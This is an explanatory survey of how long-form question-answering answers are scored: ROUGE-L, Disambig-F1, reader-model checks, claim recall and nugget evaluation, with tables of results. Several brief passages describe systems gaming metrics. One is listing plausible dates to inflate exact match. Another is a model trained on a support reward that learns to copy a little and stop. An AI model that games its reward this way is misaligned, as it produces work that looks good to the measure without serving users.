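| T5 from memory | 62.5 | 10.3 | 7.4 | 8.4 |
| T5 with one passage | 63.0 | 33.6 | 21.2 | 25.7 |
| T5 with five passages | 71.6 | 41.0 | 26.4 | 28.0 |
| JPR, one Wikipedia passage | 196.8 | 45.0 | 25.8 | 36.1 |
| People without the list of facts | 73.5 | 51.8 | 39.0 | 52.7 |
| People with the list of facts | 64.8 | 98.4 | 77.4 | 94.3 |

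STR-EM is higher than the human count for all four machine systems. The gap is widest for T5 with five passages, where the program matched 41.0% of the short answers and people found 28.0% of the facts. On those figures, roughly a third of the matches did not help readers, though that fraction is imprecise because the sample had only 45 questions.

Disambig-F1 has the opposite fault. It is below the human count in every row, and the gap in points is largest for the best answers.

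### Why good answers lose marks

The people with the list of facts scored 98.4 on STR-EM partly because the writing software warned them whenever a short answer was missing from their text. They could override the warning if they had used an equivalent form, such as "4 seasons" for "four seasons". The correct strings were therefore almost always in the text, yet these answers scored only 77.4 on Disambig-F1. Most of the 21-point gap must come from the reading-comprehension model and the word matching.

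Stelmakh and colleagues suggest two causes. One is that ASQA answers differ from the Wikipedia passages in SQuAD. The other is distractors, phrases that look like the answer to a question but answer a different one. ASQA answers contain many of them by design, since the short answers in each are often all dates or all names.

Candidate C ends with a distractor, the statement that Studebaker began selling gasoline vehicles in 1904. A reading-comprehension model asked about the first gasoline-powered car might mistakenly return "1904" instead of "1893", which would lower the score from 1 to 0.5. JPR's passages of nearly 200 words, the longest answers in the table, also have the largest gap between Disambig-F1 and the human count in proportion to their score, which fits this explanation.

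Stelmakh and colleagues also see an advantage in distractors. A system could try to raise its score by listing every plausible name or date with no explanation. That list would score well on STR-EM, but it would give a reading-comprehension model little to connect each one with its question, so Disambig-F1 should be harder to game.

### Extra claims cost nothing directly

Disambig-F1 measures only recall, because its questions cover only the facts on its list. If Candidate B also claimed that a Boston inventor had built an electric car in 1850, no question would cover that claim, and the score would stay at 1 unless the reader model returned 1850 in place of one of the other dates. Stelmakh and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and rely on ROUGE-L to penalise extra content. They also expect distractors to add a small penalty.

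A system can raise its score a lot by giving more text. Stelmakh and colleagues joined the five best Wikipedia passages that JPR found for each question and scored the result as an answer. It got 44.8 on Disambig-F1, while people who wrote answers without the list of facts got 39.0. T5 scored 26.4 with a paragraph it wrote from the same five passages. Some of that drop came from T5 leaving facts out or getting them wrong, but Disambig-F1 also doesn't increase when a system turns five passages into something a person would want to read.

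JPR's single passage scored higher than T5 with one passage on both STR-EM and Disambig-F1, but human judges in blind comparisons rated the two about level on overall impression, at 37.8 for JPR and 41.1 for T5.

### Errors of reading and errors of matching

A low Disambig-F1 can mean that the candidate lacks the fact, that the reader failed to find it, or that the program failed to recognise a correct reply. Deutsch and colleagues measured the last two problems separately for QAEval. Their reader was ELECTRA, a different language model also trained on SQuAD 2.0. One of the researchers answered about 2,900 questions by hand from machine summaries in a 2008 competition called TAC, and 2,300 more from summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news stories. They compared the reader's replies with these answers.

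| | SQuAD 2.0 | TAC 2008 | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that the text answers (%) | 50.0 | 14.2 | 36.3 |
| Reader's F1 at telling whether the text has an answer | 92.0 | 52.4 | 75.3 |
| Replies that match the expected answer exactly (%) | 88.0 | 30.5 | 33.2 |
| Word-level F1 of the replies | 94.5 | 47.2 | 52.0 |
| Replies that a person judged correct (%) | – | 84.3 | 86.3 |

(The last three rows cover only questions where the reader and the person agreed that the text had an answer.)

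The reader's main difficulty was telling whether the text contained the answer. When it rightly decided that the text did, its reply was correct about 85% of the time, but those replies received only about half the maximum score for word matching. In one case the expected answer was "The February assassination" and the reader returned "The killing of Lebanon's former PM Rafiq Hariri". Both phrases refer to the same event, but they share only the word "the", which normalisation removes, so the reply scored 0.

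The matching problem should be smaller for ASQA, where most short answers are names and dates with few synonyms. The reader's difficulty with missing answers probably matters more, especially for weak systems. People found only 8.4% of the required facts in the answers that T5 wrote from memory, so the reader should have returned "no answer" for nearly every question.

To see how much these errors harmed the final score, Deutsch and colleagues had a person do parts of QAEval's work and measured how well the scores for individual summaries then agreed with expert ratings. On the TAC summaries, the correlation (where 1 would be perfect agreement) was 0.31 for the fully automatic version, 0.43 with a person doing the reading, 0.44 with a person doing the matching, and 0.58 with a person doing both, which is close to the 0.63 of a fully manual method. The test used only 40 summaries, so none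 of these differences was statistically significant. On the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, a human reader or matcher made little difference.

QAEval was much better at ranking whole systems than single summaries. Deutsch and colleagues think this is because errors cancel out over many questions. They used about 110 questions to score each summary and over 5,000 to score each system. ASQA has only two to six questions per answer, so if the reader model misses one fact in a perfect answer to a question with two interpretations, the score drops to 0.5. Disambig-F1 is therefore very noisy for a single answer, but much steadier when averaged over the 948 development questions.

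One odd result suggests that reader models depend partly on wording. QAEval ranked systems better with model-written questions than with expert-written ones. The model's questions were clumsy and copied most of the original sentence. Deutsch and colleagues' best guess is that the extra words gave the reader more to match against the summary. If they are right, Candidate B's unusual wording could lower its Disambig-F1 score too, though probably far less than its ROUGE score.

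### Better matching

The obvious way to fix the matching step is to use a method that recognises synonyms. *Benchmarking Answer Verification Methods for Question Answering-Based Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch and Roth, 2022) compares four ways to decide whether a reader's reply means the same as the expected answer: exact match, word-level F1, BERTScore and LERC. BERTScore compares the numerical representations that a language model gives to words in context, and LERC is a model trained on 40,000 human ratings of how similar two answers are. When the expected answer was "emergency responders" and the reader returned "paramedics", exact match and word-level F1 both gave 0, BERTScore gave 0.20 and LERC gave 0.62.

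The evaluation used 600 hand-labelled pairs of phrases, 200 for each of three combinations of score and dataset. LERC was the best or statistically tied for best on all three, agreeing with the labels 85% to 88.5% of the time. Word-level F1 did well for such a simple method, agreeing 79.5% to 91% of the time.

Better answer matching did not always make QAEval better at scoring summaries. On the TAC summaries, exact match was the worst of the four methods at judging pairs of phrases, but QAEval ranked systems best when it used exact match. On a set of newer news summaries, a version of QAEval that counted every reply as correct did about as well as the best of the others. Experts had rated those summaries as very faithful to their source articles, so the facts they mentioned were usually right.

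Checking only whether the text contains an answer would fail on long answers from a model that invents facts. Candidate A gives a clear date for each car, so that check would give it full marks.

### Language models as readers

Newer work often replaces the extractive reader with a large language model that follows written instructions. *LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to evaluate summaries of long documents. The model must answer 6 to 12 questions about the source document using only what the summary states, and reply "UNANSWERABLE" if the information is missing. The share of questions it can answer is the summary's coverage score. This score doesn't check whether the answers are right, so a second score takes questions from the summary and compares the summary's answers with the document's.

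Three people then checked 390 answers from the stronger of the two language models. Of the answers that contained information, 99% were factually consistent with the document. About a quarter of the 390 were "no answer", and 12.5% of those were wrong because the document contained the information. That is about 12 mistaken "no answer" replies and 3 factual errors. Large language models are far better at reading comprehension than ELECTRA was in 2020, but most of their mistakes in this test were still missed answers.

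Language models can also help with matching. *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?* (2025) tests translated paragraphs by asking a language model questions about them and allowing it only to extract answers from the text. The same model also answers each question from the human translation, and that reply becomes the expected answer. If the model tends to return "in 1893" instead of "1893", it should do so for both texts, so the habit should not lower the score. LERC then compares the two replies. The same method could be used with ASQA, since it has human-written reference answers that a reader could answer from.

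Other projects have the language model assign a grade. *SurveyBench* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives quiz questions to a language model that may answer only from passages of a machine-written literature survey and must list the passages it used. A further step scores the reply from 0 to 10 and gives 0 if those passages don't support it. In *Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG*, Ju, Verberne and colleagues (2025) have a model directly grade how well a text answers each question, from 0 to 5, and count a grade of 3 or more as answered. This method can credit an explanation, which has no short string to match. But the grade depends only on the question and the text, with no correct answer for comparison, so a confidently stated wrong date could pass.

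A score of 0 also doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from a missing one. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026), which covers reports on the trustworthiness of news, makes this distinction by labelling each expected answer as supported, partly supported, contradicted or absent.

Researchers still use Disambig-F1. *Tree of Clarifications* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports 33.7 for a system built on GPT-3, compared with 26.4 for the best T5 system with retrieved passages. *Equipping Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models with Document Structure Awareness* (2025) reports 39.0 for its best system built on GPT-4o, and 48.2 for exact match. The 39.0 matches the score of people who answered without a list of facts, so Disambig-F1 no longer distinguishes machines from people working under those conditions. STR-EM may be the better guide for recent models, since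 it followed human ratings of ASQA answers more closely than Disambig-F1 did in Xian and colleagues' comparison.

### Where the questions come from

Both scores need a list of questions like the one in ASQA. If no such list exists, a language model can write one, but only if it has a source to work from.

Nguyen and colleagues had people check 450 questions that their model wrote from source documents. About 92% asked for key information, and 98% had an answer in the document, but only 60% of the question sets covered everything a good summary should. A summary could therefore leave out something important without lowering its score.

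Sun and colleagues wrote their topic-specific questions from paragraphs in surveys by human experts, and treated those surveys as scoring 10. The four machine systems scored between 1.5 and 3.2. A language model that compared the same machine surveys directly with human ones had given the machine surveys at least 4 out of 5 for content, so the questions revealed a lack of detail that the general grades did not reflect. But the questions were also bound to favour the human surveys, because a machine survey that covered different details equally well would have failed many of them.

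Questions like those in ELI5 are even harder to check, because the answer to "How do jellyfish function without brains?" is an explanation, with no name or date to extract. For these questions, some researchers replace the short answers with a list of claims that a good answer should include.

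## Why the two scores disagree on the same answer

The two scores rank the answers about the first American car in nearly opposite order. One answer in the table is the reference sentence with its two dates swapped. The correctness scores are what an error-free reader would give.

| | ROUGE-L | Disambig-F1 | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.905 | 0 | both dates wrong |
| Reference with dates swapped | 0.905 | 0 | both dates wrong |
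| Candidate C | 0.500 | 1 | both dates right, plus background |
| Candidate B | 0.311 | 1 | both dates right, in different words |

The reversal comes from how the two scores are calculated. Facts take up only a few of an answer's words, the same fact can be worded in many ways, and extra length lowers ROUGE-L but hardly affects Disambig-F1.

### Facts take up few of the words

Every token has the same weight in ROUGE-L. Suppose a candidate and its reference each have 65 words, about the ASQA average, and one matching word in the candidate becomes a wrong one. The longest common subsequence loses one token, so the score falls by

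$$\frac{2}{m+n} = \frac{2}{130} \approx 0.015$$

That is about 1.5 points out of 100. If the word was a complete short answer, such as "1893", Disambig-F1 falls by $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of disambiguated questions. The loss is 50 points for a question with two readings and 17 for one with six. The ratio between the two losses is

$$\frac{1/k}{2/(m+n)} = \frac{m+n}{2k}$$

For a 65-word answer with two readings, the ratio is 32.5. It grows with the length of the texts, reaching 250 for two 500-word texts. When the candidate and the reference are each a single date, $m$, $n$ and $k$ all equal 1, so the ratio is also 1 and a wrong date lowers both scores from 1 to 0. This kind of disagreement therefore appears only in longer answers.

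Stelmakh and colleagues report that, on average, AmbigQA lists 2.8 answers per question and each answer is 2.4 words long. Those answers would take up roughly seven words of a 65-word ASQA answer. A system that copied the rest of a reference but got all seven words wrong would still have a ROUGE-L of about 90.

No real system does that, but the 2022 results contain milder versions. The table lists everything Stelmakh and colleagues scored on ASQA, in order of ROUGE-L. DPR searches Wikipedia for passages, and JPR reorders DPR's results to cover several answers.

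| Answer | Words | ROUGE-L | Disambig-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question, repeated eight times | 71.6 | 15.3 | 0.2 |
| One JPR passage | 196.8 | 30.5 | 25.8 |
| T5 from memory | 62.5 | 33.5 | 7.4 |
| One DPR passage | 99.9 | 33.8 | 16.7 |
| T5 with one passage | 63.0 | 40.3 | 21.2 |
| T5 with three passages | 71.1 | 42.7 | 25.1 |
| T5 with five passages | 71.6 | 43.0 | 26.4 |
| People without the list of facts | 73.5 | 45.8 | 39.0 |
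| T5 with the human writers' sources | 82.6 | 46.6 | 59.2 |
| People with the list of facts | 64.8 | 49.4 | 77.4 |

(The last two rows use one reference for ROUGE-L, and the others use the better of two.)

T5 answering from memory and the single DPR passage score about the same on ROUGE-L, but the passage has more than twice the Disambig-F1. T5 had learned how ASQA answers are usually worded by training on 4,353 of them. The version of T5 that read retrieved passages was trained on the same answers. Its answer about the mayor's race opens by saying that the city "has had several mayoral elections", which fits the style of an ASQA answer but contains none of the required names.

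T5 answering from memory scores 3 points higher than JPR on ROUGE-L, but JPR's passages have more than three times the Disambig-F1. When judges compared pairs of answers without knowing the source, they gave JPR's passages 37.8 out of 100 for overall impression and T5's answers from memory 21.1. The sample had only 45 questions, but the judges' preferences matched Disambig-F1, the reader-based score.

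The table has ten kinds of answer, which make 45 pairs, and the two scores put 41 of those pairs in the same order. All four disagreements involve the JPR passage, which is by far the longest text. The scores differ more in the size of the gaps between answers. People with the list of facts score 50% higher than T5 answering from memory on ROUGE-L, and ten times as high on Disambig-F1.

### Different words for the same fact

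ROUGE-L penalizes a synonym as much as a wrong date. Writing "petrol" where the reference has "gasoline" shortens the longest common subsequence by one token, and so does writing "1908" for "1893". Only the wrong date makes the answer false and should lower Disambig-F1, although in practice the reader sometimes makes mistakes on unfamiliar wording too.

Two ASQA writers who worked from the same list of facts had an overlap score of only 49.6, although their answers contained nearly all the required facts. A correct answer therefore loses about 50 points because its writer chose different words, order and background details, while the copy with seven wrong words loses about 10.

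Amplayo and colleagues compare two systems' answers to "Who landed the first 900 on a skateboard?" (a 900 is a spin of two and a half turns). The reference names Tony Hawk, whom most people credit, and Danny Way, who may have done it earlier. T5 and PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, both named both men. T5's answer repeats most of the reference almost word for word, then adds two sentences about a later skateboarder. PaLM's answer is three short sentences worded differently from the reference. It scored 45.6, well below T5's answer, although Amplayo and colleagues considered it more concise and arguably easier to read.

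PaLM's answer also dates Way's trick to 1990, while the reference dates it to 1989. This difference doesn't affect Disambig-F1, because the short answers to the question are the two names.

Unlike a paraphrase, a correct answer that interprets the question differently can score low on both measures. Asked what to call animals that live in water, the ASQA writers distinguished marine animals from aquatic animals in general. T5 made a similar distinction and scored 45.0 on ROUGE-L. PaLM sorted the animals by whether they have gills, lungs or both, and scored 20.2. Amplayo and colleagues accept PaLM's answer as correct, but a reader-based check would probably mark it down too, because it never uses "marine" as a term for saltwater animals.

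Wording matters much less when references are close copies of documents that a system can see. In AQuAMuSe, a second dataset that Amplayo and colleagues used, 98% of the words in the reference answers appear in the accompanying web pages, as do 69% of the four-word sequences. A system that copies from those pages gets the expected wording along with the facts.

Amplayo and colleagues scored AQuAMuSe answers with ROUGE-L and a version of QAEval. On both scores, a model that read 30 passages (61.4 ROUGE-L, 39.2 QAEval) did better than one that read about eight (41.5 and 19.8), which did better than a version of PaLM that trained on the full dataset but saw no passages (36.6 and 14.6). The order could reverse among versions of PaLM that saw only a few examples and no passages. Tuning on 20 examples gave a higher ROUGE-L score than a prompt with five random examples (29.6 against 28.1) but a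 lower QAEval score (8.0 against 10.3).

### Length counts against only one score

The longest common subsequence can't be longer than the reference. For a candidate with more tokens than its reference, this gives ROUGE-L a ceiling:

$$\text{ROUGE-L} \le \frac{2n}{m+n} = \frac{2}{1+m/n}$$

An answer twice as long as the reference can score at most 0.67, even if it contains the whole reference. At three times the length the limit is 0.50, which is Candidate C's score, and at eight times it is 0.22. Disambig-F1 has no such limit, and extra text can lower it only by adding distractors.

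Papakostas and Papadopoulou (2023), in *Model Analysis & Evaluation for Ambiguous Question Answering*, scored raw Wikipedia passages as if they were answers to ASQA's development questions, using DPR's top one, three or five passages. The values in the two "estimated" columns come from applying the formula above to the average lengths, with a 65-word reference. These estimates are rough because applying the formula to an average length doesn't give exactly the same result as applying it to each answer and averaging.

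| DPR passages | Words | ROUGE-L | Ceiling (estimated) | Share of the reference matched (estimated) | STR-EM | Disambig-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103.5 | 31.4 | 77 | 41% | 29.3 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 310.4 | 22.1 | 35 | 64% | 44.0 | 22.8 |
| 5 | 517.3 | 16.4 | 22 | 73% | 50.8 | 25.7 |

ROUGE-L fell by almost half while Disambig-F1 rose by almost half. The five passages matched far more of the reference than one passage did, but they also added many words that didn't match, which lowered ROUGE-L. At a ROUGE-L score of 31.4, extra text raises the score only if more than about one new word in six matches the reference. Going from one passage to three, roughly one in fourteen did. Papakostas and Papadopoulou found the same pattern with BM25, an older keyword search method.

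The penalty for length is often reasonable, because few people who ask who won an election want 517 words of encyclopedia text. Papakostas and Papadopoulou trained T5-base, a smaller version of T5, to write answers from the same five passages. Its answers averaged 58 words and scored 33.9 on ROUGE-L, twice as high as the raw passages, but they scored 17.9 on Disambig-F1, where the raw passages scored 25.7.

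Han, Park and Lee (2023), in *PreWoMe*, thought the penalty was unfair for another reason. They had GPT-4 list the assumptions in a question before answering it. For "Who sings the song for stuck in the middle?", ASQA lists five readings, including a 1973 song by Stealers Wheel and a 2004 song by Clea. GPT-4's answer included the Stealers Wheel song and reasonably added songs called "Stuck in the Middle" by Tai Verdes and Boys Like Girls. Neither addition is on ASQA's list, so they would have lowered the F1 version of ROUGE-L. Han and colleagues switched to the recall version, $L/n$, which leaves out the candidate's length.

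Replacing ROUGE-L F1 with recall did not make the two scores move together. When GPT-4 listed assumptions before answering, its ROUGE-L recall rose from 43.7 to 51.0, but its Disambig-F1 rose only from 34.7 to 35.1. Adding text to an answer can't lower its recall, so longer answers might have produced much of that gain without adding any required facts. Unlike ROUGE-L F1, recall doesn't penalize useful additions, but it doesn't penalize padding either.

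When an answer is much shorter than the reference, its length lowers both scores. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, Qwen3.5-9B, with a reward for sentences that its source passages supported. The model learned to copy a little and stop. Its average ASQA answer shrank from 74 words to 14, and the share of ASQA's short answers that it contained fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. A 14-word answer can also score at most about 35 on ROUGE-L against a 65-word reference.

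Answer length also affects metrics that recognise synonyms. Xian and colleagues found that BERTScore, which compares meaning, fell as answers got longer, just as ROUGE-L did. In *RECOM* (2026), Krishnappa, Das and colleagues compared five open models on 11,528 questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit. One version of BERTScore appeared to separate the models, with gaps of up to 0.63 standard deviations between pairs. After they corrected for answer length, the largest gap was 0.09.

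The ROUGE-L scores in the same study also vary with answer length. The human replies used as references averaged 19 words. The two models that wrote 12 and 15 words per answer scored 21.1 and 21.8, and the three that wrote 27 to 33 words scored between 16.7 and 18.1. Five models are too few to prove that length caused the difference, but the lowest-scoring model wrote 32 words per answer, and its size (8 billion parameters) would not predict last place.

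Length can also distort research that depends on ROUGE indirectly. In *The Illusion of Progress*, answers of more than 100 tokens always scored below 0.3, the threshold for being labeled correct, whether they were right or wrong. Repeating the sentences of each answer four times, which adds no new claim, raised the measured accuracy of one method for detecting false statements from 0.85 to 0.96, where 0.5 is chance. This is probably because the method's signal and the ROUGE labels both depended on length.

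### Does ROUGE measure style?

Amplayo and colleagues say that ROUGE measures "stylistic similarity" to the reference answers, while reading-comprehension models measure correctness. In their list of metrics, however, they describe ROUGE-L as a measure of comprehensibility. Their experiments give some support to the "style" description.

PaLM answered ASQA questions from memory, with five worked examples in the prompt. The simplest version of the prompt used random examples, and the second used examples that each showed a different kind of ambiguity. In the other three versions, a program picked examples that resembled the question, and PaLM wrote a short plan before its answer. Depending on the version, the plan was a sentence about why the question was ambiguous, a list of precise questions with their answers, or a more compact list of readings with their answers.

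| System | Words | ROUGE-L | Disambig-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, random examples | 75.5 | 31.1 | 18.6 |
| PaLM, varied examples | 62.1 | 31.3 | 22.8 |
| PaLM, sentence as plan | 63.6 | 33.6 | 23.9 |
| PaLM, questions and answers as plan | 41.9 | 32.3 | 25.3 |
| PaLM, readings and answers as plan | 62.4 | 34.5 | 25.3 |
| PaLM, tuned on all training answers | 64.1 | 37.4 | 27.8 |
| T5 from memory | 62.5 | 31.0 | 7.4 |
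| T5 with five passages | 71.6 | 39.2 | 26.4 |

(The T5 rows have the same lengths and Disambig-F1 as in Stelmakh and colleagues' table, but their ROUGE-L is 2.5 and 3.8 points lower. ROUGE-L figures from the two papers are therefore not comparable.)

T5 answering from memory and PaLM with random examples have the same ROUGE-L score, but PaLM's Disambig-F1 is two and a half times as high. Varied examples raised Disambig-F1 by 4.2 points and ROUGE-L by only 0.2. The two kinds of list produced equal Disambig-F1, but the answers that followed a list of questions were 20 words shorter and scored 2.2 points lower on ROUGE-L. Tuned PaLM has the highest Disambig-F1, while T5 with five passages has the highest ROUGE-L.

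Amplayo and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the format of the answers. The same group of people wrote all the ASQA answers, for training and for testing, with the same template. A model that trains on thousands of these answers picks up the writers' habits, and a model that sees five examples can't. T5, when given passages, can also copy Wikipedia phrases that the human writers used. When they increased the number of examples in the prompt from five to ten, ROUGE-L rose by 0.4 and Disambig-F1 fell by 0.7. They interpret the rise in ROUGE-L as PaLM getting better at copying the format.

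Answers can move closer to the reference wording with little gain in correctness, as happened with the smallest version of PaLM, which has 8 billion parameters. With random examples, it wrote 84 words per answer and scored 21.1 on ROUGE-L and 9.2 on Disambig-F1. With the readings-and-answers plan, it wrote 64 words and scored 29.6 and 10.0. Shortening the answers while keeping the same matched words would have raised ROUGE-L only to about 24, so most of the gain came from closer wording.

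But other results don't fit the label. A question repeated eight times has nothing like the style of an ASQA answer, yet it scores 15.3. It matches the reference on subject words and on common words like "the".

Krishnappa and colleagues ran nearly the reverse test, giving each AskReddit question an answer that the same model had written for a different question. This kept the length and style the same but changed the subject. The mismatched answers averaged 12.3 on ROUGE-L, against 19.0 for the real ones. Any text of similar length and style could therefore get about two thirds of a real answer's score, and the rest came from being about the right subject. The two-thirds share may be smaller elsewhere, because they compared each answer with many replies (14 for the median question) and kept the highest score, which gave irrelevant text many chances to match.

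On ASQA, Papakostas and Papadopoulou took models that had learned the usual format and replaced their three retrieved passages with random ones.

| Model | ROUGE-L, relevant passages | ROUGE-L, random passages | Disambig-F1, relevant passages | Disambig-F1, random passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 33.7 | 20.5 | 17.8 | 0.7 |
| BART-base | 33.9 | 29.8 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| BART-large | 36.4 | 24.3 | 20.8 | 2.2 |

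T5-base's ROUGE-L fell by 13 points, probably because its answers were now about the wrong subjects, which suggests that ROUGE-L measures more than style. The answers may also have changed in length, which the comparison doesn't control for. BART-base lost only 4 points of ROUGE-L but about four fifths of its Disambig-F1. Its answers still resembled the references but didn't contain the facts that the questions asked for. On ELI5, the same kind of swap had lowered ROUGE-L by 0.2.

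ROUGE-L is therefore better described as a measure of shared wording. Style, subject and length all affect the score. The required facts affect it too, but usually by only a few points.

### Recent chat models

These results come mostly from models that had learned to write like the references, or from short prompted answers. Chat models can write much longer answers, so the formula suggests that the disagreement should have grown. Whether it has grown depends on how long researchers let the answers get.

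Answers to ASQA questions have often been short. Before its extra training, the Qwen3.5-9B model that Pham and colleagues used averaged 74 words per answer, close to the length of the references. At that length the ceiling has little effect.

*Disco-RAG* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports ROUGE-L and exact match (STR-EM) for recent open models on ASQA. Its system analyses how retrieved passages relate and plans the answer before writing it.

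| System | Exact match | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no search step | 20.1 | 30.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary search | 37.3 | 36.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Disco-RAG | 40.4 | 42.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Disco-RAG | 42.0 | 42.3 |
| FLARE (2023) | 41.3 | 34.3 |
| MAIN-RAG with Llama 3 8B (2025) | 39.2 | 42.0 |

(The last two rows are results from earlier papers on other search-based systems.)

Search added 17 points of exact match to the 8B model and 6 points of ROUGE-L. Planning the answer then added 3 points of exact match and 5 points of ROUGE-L. Search mostly helped the model include the right facts, while planning helped more with matching the references' wording. MAIN-RAG scores nearly 8 points higher than FLARE on ROUGE-L but 2 points lower on exact match.

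There is no evidence here that the gap has widened on ASQA. In 2022, T5 with five passages scored 43.0 on ROUGE-L and 41.0 on exact match, close to the scores of the best Disco-RAG system. The comparison is loose because the systems searched differently and ROUGE settings vary between papers. Exact match also only approximates a reader-based check.

*Legal Research Bench* (2026) lets models write freely. Its expert reference answers to legal questions average 536 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers averaged about 2,320. Even if an answer of that length contained an average-length expert answer word for word, its ROUGE-L would be at most 0.38. For GPT-5.5, which averaged about 990 words, the ceiling is 0.70. Longer answers tended to be more accurate across models (rank correlation about 0.7), so ROUGE-L could easily penalise some of the better models. GPT-5.5 was an exception, with the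 second-highest accuracy and one of the shortest average answer lengths.

Much of the extra length came from headings, background law and discussion of undisputed points, which the experts had left out. Such text wouldn't lower a reader's score much unless it contained distractors. A low ROUGE-L could reflect the answer's wordiness, which is a real fault, but wouldn't show whether the legal conclusion was right.

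Length is a poor guide to correctness. *RepoEviAgent* (2026) tested five models on questions about large software projects, and their answers averaged between 1,260 and 2,553 words. The best model, GLM-5.3, passed 76% of the tasks with about 1,470 words per answer. GLM-5.3-Flash wrote 1.73 times as much and passed 52%. The worst model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, wrote the shortest answers and passed 25%. A length penalty would have helped GLM-5.3 against GLM-5.3-Flash, but it would also have helped Gemini 3.8 Flash.

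When models summarize longer documents, their overlap scores can fall while another kind of score barely changes. *MMLDSum-LLM* (2026) sorted documents by length, up to about 64,000 tokens. From the shorter documents to the longest, the ROUGE-L of Qwen-VL-Max fell from 0.37 to 0.23, while the grades GPT-4o gave its summaries stayed fairly stable. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with ROUGE as part of its reward scored 0.40 on the longest documents, compared with 0.29 for GPT-5. Training on ROUGE can evidently put a small model ahead of a much stronger one on ROUGE.

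When the expected answer is short, even a brief addition can lower an overlap score. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) scored answers by word-level F1 and also had GPT-5 grade them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash tended to elaborate on yes-or-no questions, which lowered their F1 but not their grades. The study mainly compared giving a model the whole document with giving it only retrieved passages. The test conditions ranked the same under both scores, but on questions the documents could answer, the gap between the two approaches was larger under GPT-5's grades.

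## Checking answers claim by claim

When a question calls for an explanation, a list of claims that a good answer should make can replace the short answers. As in the reader-based check, a model looks for each one in the candidate answer. Related methods instead list the candidate's own claims and check each against a source.

### Claims from a reference answer

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, designed a check of this kind for ELI5. It belongs to ALCE, a benchmark that also grades fluency and citations, and it has two steps:

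1. InstructGPT, a language model, turns the reference answer into three short claims, which average 14 words.
2. An entailment model receives the candidate and one claim. It returns 1 if the claim follows from the candidate and 0 if it doesn't.

Claim recall is the share of the reference claims, $R$, that follow from the candidate $y$:

$$\text{Claim recall}(y) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \text{entails}(y, r)$$

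Wording matters much less than it does for ROUGE-L, because a paraphrase can imply a claim without sharing its words.

| Answer to ELI5 questions | ROUGE-L | Claim recall |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with ordinary search results | 20.6 | 12.0 |
| ChatGPT with the best available passages | 21.2 | 21.3 |
| LLaMA-13B with search results | 16.2 | 3.9 |
| The top search result, unedited | 19.1 | 3.0 |

The unedited search result scores close to ChatGPT on ROUGE-L but has only a quarter of ChatGPT's claim recall. Giving ChatGPT better passages nearly doubled its claim recall but barely changed its ROUGE-L. This second comparison is biased in favor of claim recall, because Gao and colleagues chose the "best" passages by their claim recall.

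An answer with a claim recall of 12% can still be helpful. People who rated ELI5 answers from three systems gave them 3.5 to 3.6 out of 5 for helpfulness. The top 100 search results for each question, combined, implied only 31.8% of the claims. The reference claims come from a Reddit user's answer, and another good answer may make different points. Claim recall therefore doesn't depend on the reference's wording, but it still depends on which points the reference makes.

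Gao and colleagues checked both steps by hand. They judged 112 of 120 claims relevant to the question and faithful to the reference. The entailment model agreed with their labels on 80% of 120 pairs, but if the candidates contained few of the claims, a program that always returned 0 might have agreed with them as often.

Large language models now seem better than entailment models at this step. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) compared two methods of judging whether a claim follows from its source sentence, using 80 hand-labelled claims. A prompted language model disagreed with the labels in 5 cases, and an entailment model in 32 or 12, depending on its settings. The test used single sentences and a different entailment model, so the result may not carry over fully to paragraphs.

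The method takes little compute. InstructGPT writes the claims once, and scoring a system on ALCE's 1,000 ELI5 questions then takes 3,000 entailment checks. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) still scores ELI5 answers with three claims per reference.

### Nuggets from documents

A list of required facts can also come from documents, without a reference answer. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations run by the US standards agency NIST, has used such lists since 2003 and calls each fact a nugget. NIST's assessors originally wrote the nuggets and checked every answer for them by hand.

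Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, gave both jobs to GPT-4o:

1. A person or a model picks out the documents that relate to the question.
2. GPT-4o reads them in turn and keeps updating a list of up to 30 nuggets, each no longer than 12 words.
3. It labels each nugget "vital" (a good answer must include it) or "okay" (useful but not essential). A program keeps the top 20.
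4. It reads the candidate and marks each nugget as fully supported, partly supported or not supported.

The main score counts only vital nuggets, and partial support earns nothing:

$$V_{\text{strict}} = \frac{\text{vital nuggets with full support}}{\text{all vital nuggets}}$$

One question asked how African rulers contributed to the triangle trade. GPT-4o judged that an answer fully supported two vital nuggets, that rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans and that their involvement was crucial to the trade's scale. It judged that the answer partially supported a third, that rulers exchanged slaves for firearms, and did not support a fourth, that they waged wars to capture more slaves. If those four were the whole vital list, the answer would score 0.5.

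Nuggets depend on the document collection, just as ALCE's claims depend on the reference. A correct point earns no credit if none of the chosen documents contains it.

The assessors took about 2.5 hours per question to write a list by hand and about one hour to edit a list that GPT-4o had drafted. They fully judged 56 questions, while the automatic version covered all 301.

Pradeep and colleagues compared automatic and human scores for 45 systems using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. On 36 questions where people edited the nuggets and matched them by hand, the automatic and human rankings of the systems had a tau of 0.887. Ranking the answers to each question separately gave an average tau of only 0.490. This average rose to 0.662 when people edited the nuggets and GPT-4o did only the matching.

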